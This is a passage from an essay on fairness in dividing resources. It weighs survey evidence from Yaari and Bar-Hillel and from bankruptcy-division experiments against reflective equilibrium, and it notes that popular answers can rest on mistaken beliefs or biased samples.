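Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that we should test a theory of justice against people's moral judgments, much as we test other theories against observations. They borrow the method, reflective equilibrium, from Rawls. We start with principles and compare what they imply in particular cases with our judgments. If the two conflict, we revise the principles, or sometimes the judgments, until they fit. When the fruit was a need, only 2 per cent of people chose the split that maximised total value, which on this view counts heavily against maximising total value as a principle.

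Knowing the formula from school or the law can't fully explain why people favour proportional division. In the Norwegian experiment, 42 per cent said they were not at all familiar with bankruptcy law, so some of the large majority who followed the proportional rule can't have learned it there. Herrero and colleagues included the story about depositors because common practice protects small deposits first, yet that story produced the strongest support for proportional division.

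A more serious problem is that a popular answer can rest on a mistake. In another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's questions, Jones and Smith have the same needs but different beliefs. Jones thinks a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, while Smith thinks both fruits contain 50. Of 145 respondents, 51 per cent gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith the rest, because each man would then believe he had 800 milligrams. But Jones and Smith can't both be right, so their beliefs don't show that they would get equal amounts. More than half of a group of 44 economists and graduate students chose the same split, even with several weeks to think about it.

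Agreement among participants is also weak evidence of what other people think. These studies come from a handful of countries, and students rarely have to live on a pension or depend on unpaid wages. I think agreement among outsiders is a modest reason to believe that a rule is fair, and a better one when it holds after the story changes, as support for the proportional rule among creditors does. Claimants' views are weaker evidence. If Clara says that equal awards is the fairest rule, her opinion would count for more if she had given it before she knew that her claim was the smallest.
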